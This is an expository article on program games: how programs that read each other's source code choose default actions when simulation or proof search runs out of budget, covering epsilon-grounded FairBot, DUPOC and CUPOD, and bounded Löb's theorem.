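# What a program should do when it cannot predict its opponent: default actions in program games

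## Program games and checks that end without an answer

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other program's source code and then chooses an action for the player. Game theorists and computer scientists study these games because access to source code lets a player commit to cooperating on the condition that the opponent cooperates too, which is not possible in an ordinary one-off game. To apply that condition, a program must predict what its opponent will do. It may fail because the opponent takes too long to run, or because the opponent's action depends on what the first program does. The program still has to act, so the player who submits it must decide in advance whether it should then cooperate, defect or choose at random.

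### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of the research uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried out on two colleagues in 1950. Two players choose, each without knowing the other's choice, between cooperating and defecting. The worked examples use these payoffs, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
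| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the usual notation, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), T=3 is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R=2 is the reward for mutual cooperation, P=0 is the punishment for mutual defection, and S=−1 is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce the same dilemma.

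If the opponent cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the opponent defects, the player gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defection is one point better in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation. Two players who defect get 0 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

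The dominance argument compares the player's two options while holding the opponent's action fixed. This is correct when neither choice can influence the other, but not when the opponent's action can depend on what the player has submitted.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the opponent's source code as input and outputs either "cooperate" or "defect". The two outputs determine the payoffs from the table above. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) calls the same setting an "open-source game" and describes a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs.

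The simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, since no program can get more than 0 against DefectBot. More generally, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that every equilibrium in definite actions of the ordinary game is also a program equilibrium. Letting programs read each other's source code makes better outcomes possible but does not rule out mutual defection.

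The oldest way to get a better outcome is to submit a program that compares the opponent's text with its own, character by character, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both get 2. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, a loss of at least two points. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable even though the game is played only once.

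Three authors arrived at this program separately. R. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 article, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, published a working version in BASIC and learned of McAfee's article only as the paper went to print. Howard credited the idea to the economist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their own code numbers written on their foreheads. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, named the concept and extended the result beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. In any game, such programs can sustain every combination of expected payoffs that players can produce by acting independently, whether or not they randomize, provided each player gets at least as much as the others could limit that player to by punishing.

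A program that stored its full text for comparison would also have to store that copy, a copy of the copy, and so on. Howard avoided this problem by writing a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that the other text has exactly this form, a passage and then the same passage in quotation marks. Programmers call a program that can reproduce its own text a quine. Most later authors skip the construction and give each program access to its own code. Oesterheld (2022) remarks in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that this changes none of the results there.

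Howard also worked out how copy-checkers would fare in a mixed population. Take five copy-checkers and five DefectBots, and let every player meet every other once. With the payoffs above, each copy-checker gets 2 from each of its four copies and 0 from the rest, 8 points in all, while each DefectBot gets nothing. (Howard's own payoffs, in which mutual defection is worth 1, give 13 against 9.)

The copy-checker's weakness is that it compares texts, and text is a poor guide to behavior. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that adding one comment, which has no effect on what a program does, makes the original defect against the altered version. Howard had noticed that a few extra spaces do the same. Two players who both want to cooperate and both write copy-checkers will get 0 each unless they have agreed on every character. Even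 the two earliest examples would have defected against each other, because Howard wrote in BASIC and McAfee in the language of recursion theory, as *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) notes.

Howard suggested a partial repair, which is to compare only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the rest of the two programs could differ. LaVictoire and colleagues consider another, a list of approved opponents, but two programs can then cooperate only if their programmers anticipated each other. Both repairs still match text. Comparing two finite texts always ends, an advantage that the copy-checker's more flexible successors lose.

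### Simulation and proof search

A conditional cooperator in the wider sense is a program whose cooperation depends on what it determines about the opponent's action, whatever the opponent's text looks like. There are two main ways to determine that action.

One way for a program to predict its opponent's action is simulation, which means running the opponent's code with the program's own source code as the input. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, prefer this method for practical reasons. It gives the same result for any two programs that behave alike, and it works on programs that are very hard to interpret, such as large neural networks.

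The other is proof search, in which the program looks for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, or that it will defect. This requires a proof system, which consists of axioms (statements taken as given) and rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a finite text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules, so a computer can check it mechanically. Logicians can encode program texts and the steps of a computation as numbers. This turns the claim that a certain program cooperates when it reads a certain source code into a claim about whole numbers, which can be expressed in a system such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

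Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, write the search in a few lines of Python. Their function goes through all strings up to a given length in alphabetical order and passes each one to a proof checker. It returns "true" as soon as it finds a valid proof of the statement, and "false" if there is none within the limit. The running time grows exponentially with the permitted length, so a practical version would need a cleverer search order. The limit applies to characters rather than lines because, as Critch had observed earlier, a three-line proof is little use if its first line is too long for any computer to store.

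A proof system is sound if every statement it proves is true. Soundness makes proof search safe for a program that cooperates only when it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates. No opponent can defect against the program while it cooperates, so it never receives the sucker payoff of −1. LaVictoire and colleagues call such a program unexploitable.

Soundness does not allow a program to conclude anything from a failed search. If a program looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates and finds none, the opponent may be a defector, or it may be a cooperator whose cooperation takes a longer proof to establish. A program that treats the failed search as proof that the opponent won't cooperate is therefore guessing. Duclaux and colleagues distinguish the absence of a short proof of a statement from the existence of a proof of its negation.

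Simulation and proof search are closely related. Duclaux and colleagues describe a successful simulation as a concrete proof of what the simulated program does, since the record of the run establishes the result. But a proof can be far shorter than the run. If a program counts to a billion and then cooperates, a simulation has to go through the whole count, while a short proof can show that the count ends and the program then cooperates. Simulation has the advantage when the program is a neural network that runs quickly but has no structure that a short proof could use.

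### Why a check can fail to give an answer

Every practical check has a budget, which is a maximum number of steps for a simulation or a maximum proof length for a proof search. A check is unresolved if it uses up its budget without showing what the opponent will do.

Often an answer exists, but finding it would exceed the program's budget. Critch and colleagues illustrate this with a program that defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. They match it with DefectBot, about the easiest opponent to predict. With a budget of ten characters, the program finds no proof, because none is that short, so it cooperates and gets −1. With a budget of a billion characters, which they put at about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof, defects and gets 0. A larger budget fixes this kind of failure, at least for the opponent at hand.

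Suppose that both players submit programs that simulate the opponent and copy its action. The first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so no copy ever returns an action. Howard described this regress in 1988 and concluded that the rules would have to set a time limit. Doubling the limit does not cure the regress, because the programs only add more layers of simulation. Two proof searches can fall into a similar-looking circle, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb allows some of these searches to end with an answer.

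Some pairings of this kind have no right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a player who does the same as the opponent, paired with a player who does the opposite. No pair of actions fits both descriptions. If both players imitate, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit, and the descriptions don't determine which one occurs. The behavior of the actual programs depends on details of their code, including what happens when a simulation runs out of time.

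The remaining obstacle is that no program can always stop and correctly predict the action of every program against every opponent. The proof resembles Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a perfect predictor existed, someone could write a program that uses it to predict its own action and then does the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong.

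Oesterheld notes that a proof search with no limit on length is not a computer program in the usual sense, because it may run forever. Cooper and colleagues wanted their programs to detect whether an opponent's output depends on its private random numbers. No method can determine this for all programs, so their programs instead check whether the opponent reads those numbers at all, which a simulation can detect as it runs.

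Even if a game avoids the halting problem by admitting only programs that stop within a fixed time, a program may not have time to simulate its opponent. A program with enough extra time can always run its opponent to the end, but two opponents cannot both have more time than each other. Howard similarly concluded, from a hierarchy of simulators with increasing step limits, that for every program there is another that can forecast its moves, and that no program ranks above all the rest.

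A program that runs out of budget usually cannot tell which of these obstacles it has met. A simulation that has run for a million steps without a result looks the same whether the opponent would have answered one step later or never. The program therefore has to use the same default action against very different kinds of opponents.

### The default action and its two mistakes

The default action is the action that a program takes when its check is unresolved. Howard's program would simulate its opponent for N steps and copy the result if there was one. If the opponent had not finished, the program would "(say) play D". The "say" suggests that Howard attached little importance to the choice. Critch and colleagues use the term "default action" and stress that a program that reaches no conclusion still does something, even if it only delays.

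Either default can be a mistake. False cooperation means cooperating by default with an opponent that defects. The program gets −1 instead of the 0 it would have got by defecting, and its opponent gets three points more.

False defection means defecting by default on an opponent that cooperates, or on one that would have cooperated had the default been different. In a single match, it hurts the program itself only when the opponent reacts to the default, as a conditional cooperator may well do. If the opponent cooperates regardless, the program gets 3 instead of 2, and the opponent drops from 2 to −1. If the opponent's cooperation depends on the program's own, both defect and each gets 0 instead of 2.

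### When a program returns nothing

A program's author writes its default action into the code. The game's designer must separately supply a rule for programs that never return an action. A program with a budget and a default always returns an action, so this rule never applies to it directly. The rule can still affect that program, because its opponent may run forever.

Authors have chosen different rules for programs that do not stop. Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops, which always stop, and assigned a very bad payoff to anyone who submitted an invalid program. Duclaux and colleagues admit only sets of programs that all stop when they meet one another. Oesterheld allows a game to treat a program that does not stop as if it had returned some fixed action, such as defection. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined when a program does not stop. When they consider programs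 in general, they add restrictions so that no player can gain by stalling on purpose. A tournament held in 2013 also needed its own rule.

Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allows arbitrary programs and reduces a player's payoff by a tiny fraction for every step of computation. A program that never returns an action gets zero, and an opponent that returns one gets the best payoff its action could have earned, reduced for computation time. Fortnow assumes that no payoff in the underlying game is negative, so zero is at least as bad as any of them. With the payoffs used here, zero would be no worse than mutual defection and better than the sucker payoff.

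The payoff from a default action can depend on how the game treats programs that never halt. Suppose a program cooperates by default when its simulation runs out of time, and its opponent loops forever. If the game counts endless looping as defection, this is false cooperation and the program gets −1. Under Fortnow's rule it gets 2, the most that cooperation can earn, minus the small charge for time. A program that defects by default would get 0 under the first rule and 3 under Fortnow's, again minus the charge. Defection is one point better against this opponent under either rule, since an opponent that never finishes running cannot respond to the default.

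## When a simulation of the opponent runs out of time

### Simulators with a step limit

A programmer can make any simulation stop by limiting its length. A step-limited simulator, such as the program Howard described, copies the opponent's action if the simulation ends within n steps and otherwise plays its default. BudgetBot, an example in *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, simulates the opponent for up to one second and defects if the simulation has not finished by then.

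The time limit hardly matters against CooperateBot and DefectBot, because both return an action almost at once. The simulator gets 2 against CooperateBot and 0 against DefectBot, whatever its default action. The default matters when the opponent is slow, as another simulator usually is.

Suppose two copies of a program, A and B, each have a budget of 1,000 steps for simulating the other. When A runs B, the simulated B starts its own 1,000-step simulation of A and cannot return an action until that simulation ends. It therefore needs slightly more than 1,000 steps, but A cuts it off at step 1,000, just before it would have played its default. The same thing happens when B runs A, so each program plays its default without having learned anything about the other, even if both budgets are raised to a million steps.

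Unequal budgets give a different result. Suppose A has 10,000 steps, B has 1,000, and simulating one step takes a program three steps of its own. A then needs about 3,000 steps to simulate B until B runs out of steps and plays its default, which A copies. B times out before its simulation of A produces an action, because A has to finish simulating B before it can act. Both programs therefore play B's default. A gets an answer only if the ratio of its budget to B's is larger than the simulation overhead, which is three here. If A had 2,000 steps, it would time out too, and each program would play its own default.

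The table gives the payoffs for all four combinations of defaults, with A's payoff first.

| A's default | B's default | Both budgets 1,000 | A has 10,000, B has 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3, −1 | 2, 2 |
| Defect | Defect | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the two programs have equal budgets but different defaults, one player gets the sucker payoff. If their budgets differ, both players always choose the same action, and they cooperate whenever the program with the smaller budget cooperates by default.

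An opponent may also run past the time limit on purpose, as some entrants in real contests did. Suppose it counts to a million and then defects. A simulator that cooperates by default gets −1, while the opponent gets 3. If the simulator defects by default instead, both get 0.

Two simulators that cooperate by default are not a program equilibrium, because either player could submit the slow defector and get 3 instead of the 2 from mutual cooperation. A larger time budget helps only until a player makes the defector count further. Two simulators that defect by default are not an equilibrium either. They get 0 each, and a player who switches to CooperateBot gets 2, because the other program's simulation of CooperateBot finishes and returns "cooperate".

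A reader's comment under *A failed solution to open-source game theory* suggests a different way to count steps. Each program would receive an allotment of "gas" and pass part of it to any simulation it starts. The innermost simulation would then run out first, play its default, and leave the programs above it enough steps to copy the result. Two copies that cooperate by default would cooperate because their checks succeeded rather than failed. However, a program could use the size of its allotment to detect whether the game is real. An opponent could cooperate when it has less than the full allotment and defect when it has all of it. Every simulation of this opponent would show cooperation, so the simulator would cooperate and get −1.

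### Stopping at random

The risk of endless nesting led Duclaux and colleagues to concentrate on programs that search for proofs. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) kept simulation but replaced the step limit with a random event. Its program, ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates with a small probability ε without running the opponent. With the remaining probability, 1−ε, it simulates the opponent playing against ε-grounded FairBot and copies the opponent's action. The unconditional cooperation, called the grounding action, takes the place of a default. The program plays it without information about the opponent, but a random draw triggers it rather than an exhausted budget.

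When two of these programs meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first, and so on. Each call has a probability ε of stopping the chain. The probability that the chain continues past k calls is (1−ε)^k, which shrinks toward zero as k grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. At ε=0.05, the chain is still going after 20 calls in 36 percent of cases, after 100 in 0.6 percent, and after 200 in about one case in 28,000.

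The average number of simulations is (1−ε)/ε, which is 19 at ε=0.05 and 99 at ε=0.01. Only one of the two programs needs to stop at random for both to halt. Oesterheld notes in the later paper on compatibility that a program with ε=0, which always simulates and copies, also halts against one with a positive ε.

The action that ends the chain determines the outcome, however small ε is. The innermost call returns "cooperate", the call that started it copies this, and the copying continues up to the real game, so both players cooperate every time and get 2 each. If only the grounding action changes, so that the program defects with probability ε and otherwise copies, the innermost call returns "defect", and both players defect every time and get 0 each.

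Two programs with different grounding actions end up between always cooperating and always defecting. If A grounds in cooperation and B in defection, each with probability ε=0.05, A cooperates about 51 percent of the time and B about 49 percent, and each gets roughly one point on average. If B's probability falls to 0.005, both cooperate about 91 percent of the time. As with step limits, the program that tends to stop sooner has more influence on both actions.

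Daniel Filan, who interviewed Oesterheld for episode *49* of the podcast AXRP (2026), called this long exchange a little wasteful, since a smaller ε means more nested calls that all return the same answer. Oesterheld agreed and suggested that a compiler could recognize the pattern, draw the depth of the chain directly from its probability distribution, and work out the result without running the calls. When the opponent is a copy of the program, even the depth doesn't matter, because copying "cooperate" any number of times gives "cooperate".

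Even if a program stops its simulations at random, its opponent can still run out of time. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that BudgetBot can time out against ε-grounded FairBot. When it does, it defects on an opponent whose only unconditional action is to cooperate. How often this happens depends on how many nested calls fit into BudgetBot's one-second limit. BudgetBot never stops at random, so the chain can end only at a call to ε-grounded FairBot, which is every other call. At ε=0.05, the chain outlasts the limit in about 8 percent of cases if 100 calls fit, and in about 60 percent if the programs are slow and only 20 fit.

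If the opponent loops forever without simulating anything, ε-grounded FairBot also runs forever with probability 1−ε. Its programmer has to either rely on the game's rule for programs that never return an action, or add a step limit and choose a default action.

### How much unconditional cooperation is safe

A larger ε shortens the chain but gives more away to defectors. Suppose that the opponent cooperates with probability q. Then ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1−ε)q, since it either grounds or copies a fresh run of the opponent. With the payoffs used here, the opponent gains 3 points when the program cooperates and pays 1 point for its own cooperation, so its expected payoff is

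3[ε + (1−ε)q] − q = 3ε + (2−3ε)q.

A CooperateBot (q=1) gets 2, and a DefectBot (q=0) gets 3ε. If ε is at most 2/3, then 3ε is at most 2, and no opponent can do better than by cooperating. Two copies form a program equilibrium when 0 < ε ≤ 2/3. Oesterheld states the same bound for payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, each one point higher than the payoffs used here.

At ε=0.05 the program is well within the bound. On average, DefectBot earns 0.15 points against it and the program loses 0.05. The program is exploitable, since it sometimes cooperates while DefectBot defects, but an opponent earns much less by exploiting it than by cooperating with it. By contrast, a step-limited simulator that cooperates by default gives the slow defector 3 points in every match.

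The small chance of cooperating with DefectBot can also lead other conditional cooperators to defect. Oesterheld's 2022 paper considers a version of PrudentBot, a proof-based program that cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot with at least a certain probability. At ε=0.05, ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot 95 percent of the time, so PrudentBot cooperates with it if the required probability is 90 percent but defects if it is 99 percent. When PrudentBot defects, ε-grounded FairBot does too, except in the 5 percent of cases in which it grounds.

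ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which costs it a point, since it could have had 3 by defecting. In the AXRP interview Filan considered this a defect of the program. Oesterheld was less sure. A strategic player might choose at random between CooperateBot, a second program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot, a third that applies the same test using the second, and so on. Anyone who defects on the CooperateBot in this series then loses the cooperation of the next program. Oesterheld nevertheless expected real tournaments to contain few such schemes and many careless entries, against which defecting on CooperateBot would pay. An author can add a rule that defects on any program that never reads its opponent's code, though Oesterheld found such additions unsatisfying because they catch only particular kinds of unconditional cooperator.

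### Chains of simulations as repeated games

The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld generalized this resemblance to a correspondence between nested simulations and repeated play.

The calls in the chain correspond to rounds of a repeated game, starting with the innermost call. That call has no earlier action to respond to, so it matches the first round, and its grounding action matches tit for tat's opening move. The next call responds to that action, as a player does in the second round. The outermost call produces the action in the real game and matches the last round. Because each call stops the chain with probability ε, the number of calls has the same distribution as the number of rounds in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after every round.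 At ε=0.05, the average is 20 rounds, of which 19 are simulated and one is real.

The payoffs also match. A player who always defects against tit for tat gets 3 in the first round and 0 in every later one. With an average of 20 rounds, this comes to 0.15 per round, which is what DefectBot gets against ε-grounded FairBot. Two players who use tit for tat get 2 in each round, as two copies of ε-grounded FairBot do in the real game. A program grounded in defection corresponds to a version of tit for tat that opens with defection, and two players who use that version never cooperate.

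Oesterheld's general construction combines a grounding action with a rule for responding to the action that a simulation returns. Any repeated-game strategy that depends only on the opponent's last move fits this form, including generous tit for tat, which sometimes cooperates after a defection. The program inherits properties of the strategy, such as how far an opponent can exploit it. The method also applies to other two-player games, where a program might respond to a slightly selfish action with another slightly selfish action instead of outright defection.

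Strategies that need more than the opponent's last move do not fit this approach. Grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection, needs the whole history, and win-stay, lose-shift needs the player's own last move as well as the opponent's. To get this information, a program would have to run several simulations at each step, and random stopping can then fail to end them.

### Several simulations at once

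A program with two opponents faces this problem if it takes the obvious approach of simulating both. Each call then starts 2(1−ε) new calls on average, which is more than one whenever ε is below one half. Cooper and colleagues show that the calls can multiply faster than they die out. At ε=0.05, the tenth level of nesting contains more than 600 simulations on average. A call stops if it grounds, which has probability ε, or if both of its simulations stop, so the probability h that the whole process stops satisfies h = ε + (1−ε)h². The relevant solution is h = ε/(1−ε), about 5 percent at ε=0.05, so the program never acts in the other 95 percent of cases.

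In some games one simulation is enough. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives one point to every player and each defector keeps two points instead. If each program picks one of the other two players at random and copies that player's simulated action, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3. This works because defection punishes everyone, so the program does not need to work out who defected first.

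One simulation is not enough when the punishment has to fall on a particular player. If program 1 simulates player 2's program and observes a defection, player 2 may have cheated or may have been responding to a simulated defection by player 3. The simulation does not distinguish the two cases, and punishing the wrong player would reward the culprit.

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems for programs that share a source of randomness. All programs receive the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and treats that count as the number of earlier rounds. With ε=0.05 and a sequence that begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, the count is three. The program then simulates every player, including itself, on versions of the sequence with numbers removed from the start. Removing one number gives a count of two, removing two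 gives one, and removing three gives zero. When the count is zero, the simulated programs act without simulating anyone. All branches therefore stop at the same number, and the program obtains the full history of three rounds.

A program that is certain to halt can still take too long to run. Many branches repeat the same simulation, and this repetition makes the average running time infinite when at least two of the programs have an ε below one half. Storing and reusing each result solves this, because each round has only as many distinct simulations as there are players. The average running time then grows as a power of 1/ε if each program's rule for responding to the history is quick to compute.

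With shared randomness, these programs can sustain every combination of payoffs in which each player gets strictly more than the others could hold that player to, which is nearly everything that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can sustain. They can also sustain outcomes that require coordinated randomization, such as using a common coin flip to choose which player's preferred outcome to play. The programs do not need identical source code, but the programmers must coordinate on how the programs use the random numbers. If they choose different values of ε, the programs still halt but no longer match a repeated game exactly.

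Players without a public source of random numbers could create one. Each would include a random string in their submitted program, and the programs would combine the strings so that no player alone could bias the result. Cooper and colleagues note that a finite string allows only a finite number of rounds, so a program that recognizes the last possible round can defect there, since no simulation could include it. The gas proposal has a similar weakness. Cooper and colleagues hope that long strings would make defecting this way impractical.

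### What private coin flips cannot achieve

Without shared randomness, each program passes its own random numbers to the programs it simulates. The simulations still halt, but two players can get different histories from them. One player's simulations may show a third player defecting while the other's show everyone cooperating, so the two don't punish the third player together.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the damage with an example in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects alone, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing. One pirate who hires a lawyer cannot stop a defector, but if two hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does.

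Suppose all three pirates submit programs of this kind that cooperate with one another, and pirate 1 then switches to a program that defects with probability 3/4. The new program bases its choice on a random number that stays the same throughout each opponent's simulations, so running more rounds doesn't make the opponent more likely to detect the defection. Each of the other two programs detects it with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other. If they respond to detection by hiring a lawyer, both hire one only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages 10.75 pieces. If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66. Both figures exceed 10, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium. With shared randomness it can be, because the other two pirates then hire their lawyers in the same cases.

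Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that rely only on simulation cannot sustain full cooperation in the pirates' game without shared randomness. The proof assumes that no program can stop another from halting merely by choosing a different action. They leave open exactly which outcomes such programs can reach.

Other designs can still improve on programs that all simulate one another. In one of the paper's examples, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2. Money sent doubles to $6, and player 2 either returns $4 or keeps everything. Player 2 can submit a program that always returns the $4, while player 1's program simulates it twice, with separate random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs return the $4. Two runs are necessary because with only one, player 2 could keep everything a quarter of the time and raise their average payoff from $2 to $2.25. With two runs, keeping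 everything any fraction of the time lowers player 2's average payoff. The second run causes no halting problem because player 2's program doesn't simulate any other program.

Private randomness does no harm in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. In these games, whether two punishments happen together doesn't affect the average payoff, and Cooper and colleagues recover nearly the full range of outcomes that independent players can reach. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is such a game, since cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the opponent's by 3, whatever the opponent does.

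## Opposite defaults in programs that search for proofs

A program that searches for proofs about its opponent reads the opponent's source code without running it, so two such programs never start an endless chain of simulations. Each search ends when it finds a proof or reaches its budget. Critch and colleagues studied two of these programs, DUPOC and CUPOD, which have opposite defaults. With enough computing power, each program does the opposite of its default against a copy of itself.

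### DUPOC and CUPOD

DUPOC is short for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation". With a budget of k characters, it works like this:

```
DUPOC(k), on reading an opponent's source code:
    search all texts of at most k characters for a proof of
        "the opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k)"
    if the search finds a proof: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

CUPOD, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", exchanges the two actions throughout:

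```
CUPOD(k), on reading an opponent's source code:
    search all texts of at most k characters for a proof of
        "the opponent defects against CUPOD(k)"
    if the search finds a proof: defect
    otherwise: cooperate
```

The budget is part of the code, so DUPOC(10) and DUPOC(1,000) are different programs. Many authors, including Levine (2026) in *Math for AI safety*, call DUPOC by its older name, FairBot.

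Because the proof system is sound, DUPOC cooperates only with opponents that really do cooperate, so no opponent can exploit it.

Soundness protects CUPOD's opponents in the same way. If CUPOD defects, it must have found a proof that the opponent defects, so the opponent does defect. CUPOD therefore never exploits a cooperator, so it never gets 3. Neither argument depends on the budget, so both guarantees hold for every k.

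Each program can still make one kind of mistake: false defection for DUPOC and false cooperation for CUPOD.

### How the budget decides whether a program uses its default

The budget matters even against the simplest opponents. CUPOD(10) plays its default against DefectBot, while CUPOD(10^9) does not. Duclaux and colleagues note that a proof is at least as long as its conclusion, because it has to contain that conclusion. "DefectBot defects against CUPOD(10)" is longer than ten characters, so CUPOD(10) cannot find a proof of it.

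A billion characters are enough because DefectBot ignores its input. One general proof of fixed length can show that DefectBot defects against CUPOD(k) for every k. Applying it to a particular k adds only the characters needed to write k, which is ten digits for a billion, so the budget grows much faster than the proof as k increases. Critch and colleagues think a hardworking undergraduate could write out the whole proof by hand. Duclaux and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that DUPOC cooperates with CooperateBot once k is large enough.

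The table gives the payoffs, with the proof-searching program's payoff first.

| | Very small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC against CooperateBot | 3, −1 | 2, 2 |
| DUPOC against DefectBot | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| CUPOD against CooperateBot | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| CUPOD against DefectBot | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

When DUPOC meets DefectBot or CUPOD meets CooperateBot, the program searches for a proof of a false statement. A sound system contains no such proof, so the program plays its default at every budget, and the default matches the opponent's action. In the other two matches the statement is true, and the program plays its default only when its budget is too small to find the proof. With a budget large enough to find the proof, CUPOD gains a point by defecting against DefectBot, while DUPOC loses a point by cooperating with CooperateBot, which would have cooperated anyway.

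### Why most people expect the search to fail

The outcome is much harder to predict when DUPOC(k) meets a copy of itself. Both copies run the same code on the same input, so they choose the same action, and each gets either 2 or 0. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Since the two are identical, DUPOC has to prove that it will cooperate before it can cooperate. Similarly, CUPOD has to prove that it will defect before it can defect against its copy.

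Critch and colleagues describe three ways of reasoning about this circle that lead people to conclude that the search fails. Some people try to work up from smaller budgets, as they might work through the rounds of a repeated game. But DUPOC(k) looks for a proof about DUPOC(k), not about versions with smaller budgets. With no simpler case to start from, the problem looks intractable. If no short proof can settle it, both programs run out of budget and defect.

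The programs are deterministic and always stop, so for any given k only one outcome is possible, although both cooperation and defection can seem possible. If the copies cooperate, there may be a proof that they do, and finding it would make them cooperate. If they defect, there is no such proof, and its absence makes them defect. Someone who sees no way to write a short proof will again conclude that the copies defect.

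The most common argument compares the search to a stack overflow, the error that occurs when a program keeps calling itself until it runs out of memory. To prove that the first copy cooperates, one apparently has to prove that it finds a proof that the second copy cooperates. That requires proving that the second copy finds a proof that the first cooperates, and so on. Such a proof would be infinitely long and so exceed any budget.

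Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several presentations. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 percent expected the search to run out and DUPOC to defect. For large k they were wrong, because a short proof exists, contrary to what all three arguments assume.

### Löb's theorem

The proof exists because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □p for the statement "p has a proof". Löb's theorem is:

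If the proof system can prove □p → p, then it can prove p.

The condition is that the system can prove "if p has a proof, then p is true". Someone who trusts the system will believe this about every p, but Levine stresses that the theorem concerns what the system can prove about itself. For most statements, it can't prove this. For example, 0=1 is false, so proving "if 0=1 has a proof, then 0=1 is true" amounts to proving that the system is free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel had shown that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

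The condition does hold for some statements that a proof would cause to be true. Critch and colleagues recount a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan uses Löb's theorem to argue that the cure must work. DUPOC's cooperation with its copy is similar, because a proof that it will cooperate makes it cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues (2014) used this theorem in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* to show that programs with no limit on their proof searches can cooperate. No computer can run such programs, as Critch explains in the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalls that several people expected the result to carry over to limited searches. Critch had not seen a satisfactory proof and suspected the claim might be hard to write up because it was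 false.

Critch proved it in 2016. The bounded theorem concerns a statement p[k] about a number k, such as "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)". Write □ₖp[k] for "p[k] has a proof of at most k characters". In the form needed here, the theorem is:

If the proof system can prove that □ₖp[k] → p[k] for all k above some number, then p[k] has a proof of at most k characters for every sufficiently large k.

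To apply it to two copies of DUPOC, let p[k] be the statement that DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k).

1. Suppose that p[k] has a proof of at most k characters.
2. DUPOC(k) checks every text up to that length, so its search succeeds.
3. Its code then makes it cooperate, so p[k] is true.
4. These steps use only the program's code, and the proof system can carry them out for all k at once. The condition of the theorem therefore holds.
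5. By the theorem, p[k] really does have a proof of at most k characters once k is above the threshold. Both copies find a proof and cooperate, and each player gets 2.

For CUPOD, let p[k] be the statement that CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k). A proof of this statement within the budget would make CUPOD defect, so the condition holds again. Above the threshold, each copy finds a proof that the other will defect, and both players get 0. Critch and colleagues report that many readers expected CUPOD to reach mutual cooperation more easily than DUPOC, because CUPOD never exploits anyone and so seems nicer.

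### How a finite proof avoids the circle

The proof of the theorem replaces the endless chain of proofs about proofs with a single sentence that refers to itself. For two copies of DUPOC, this sentence, Ψ, is "If this sentence has a short proof, then both programs cooperate," where "short" means well under k characters. Logicians have standard methods for writing such sentences as statements about numbers.

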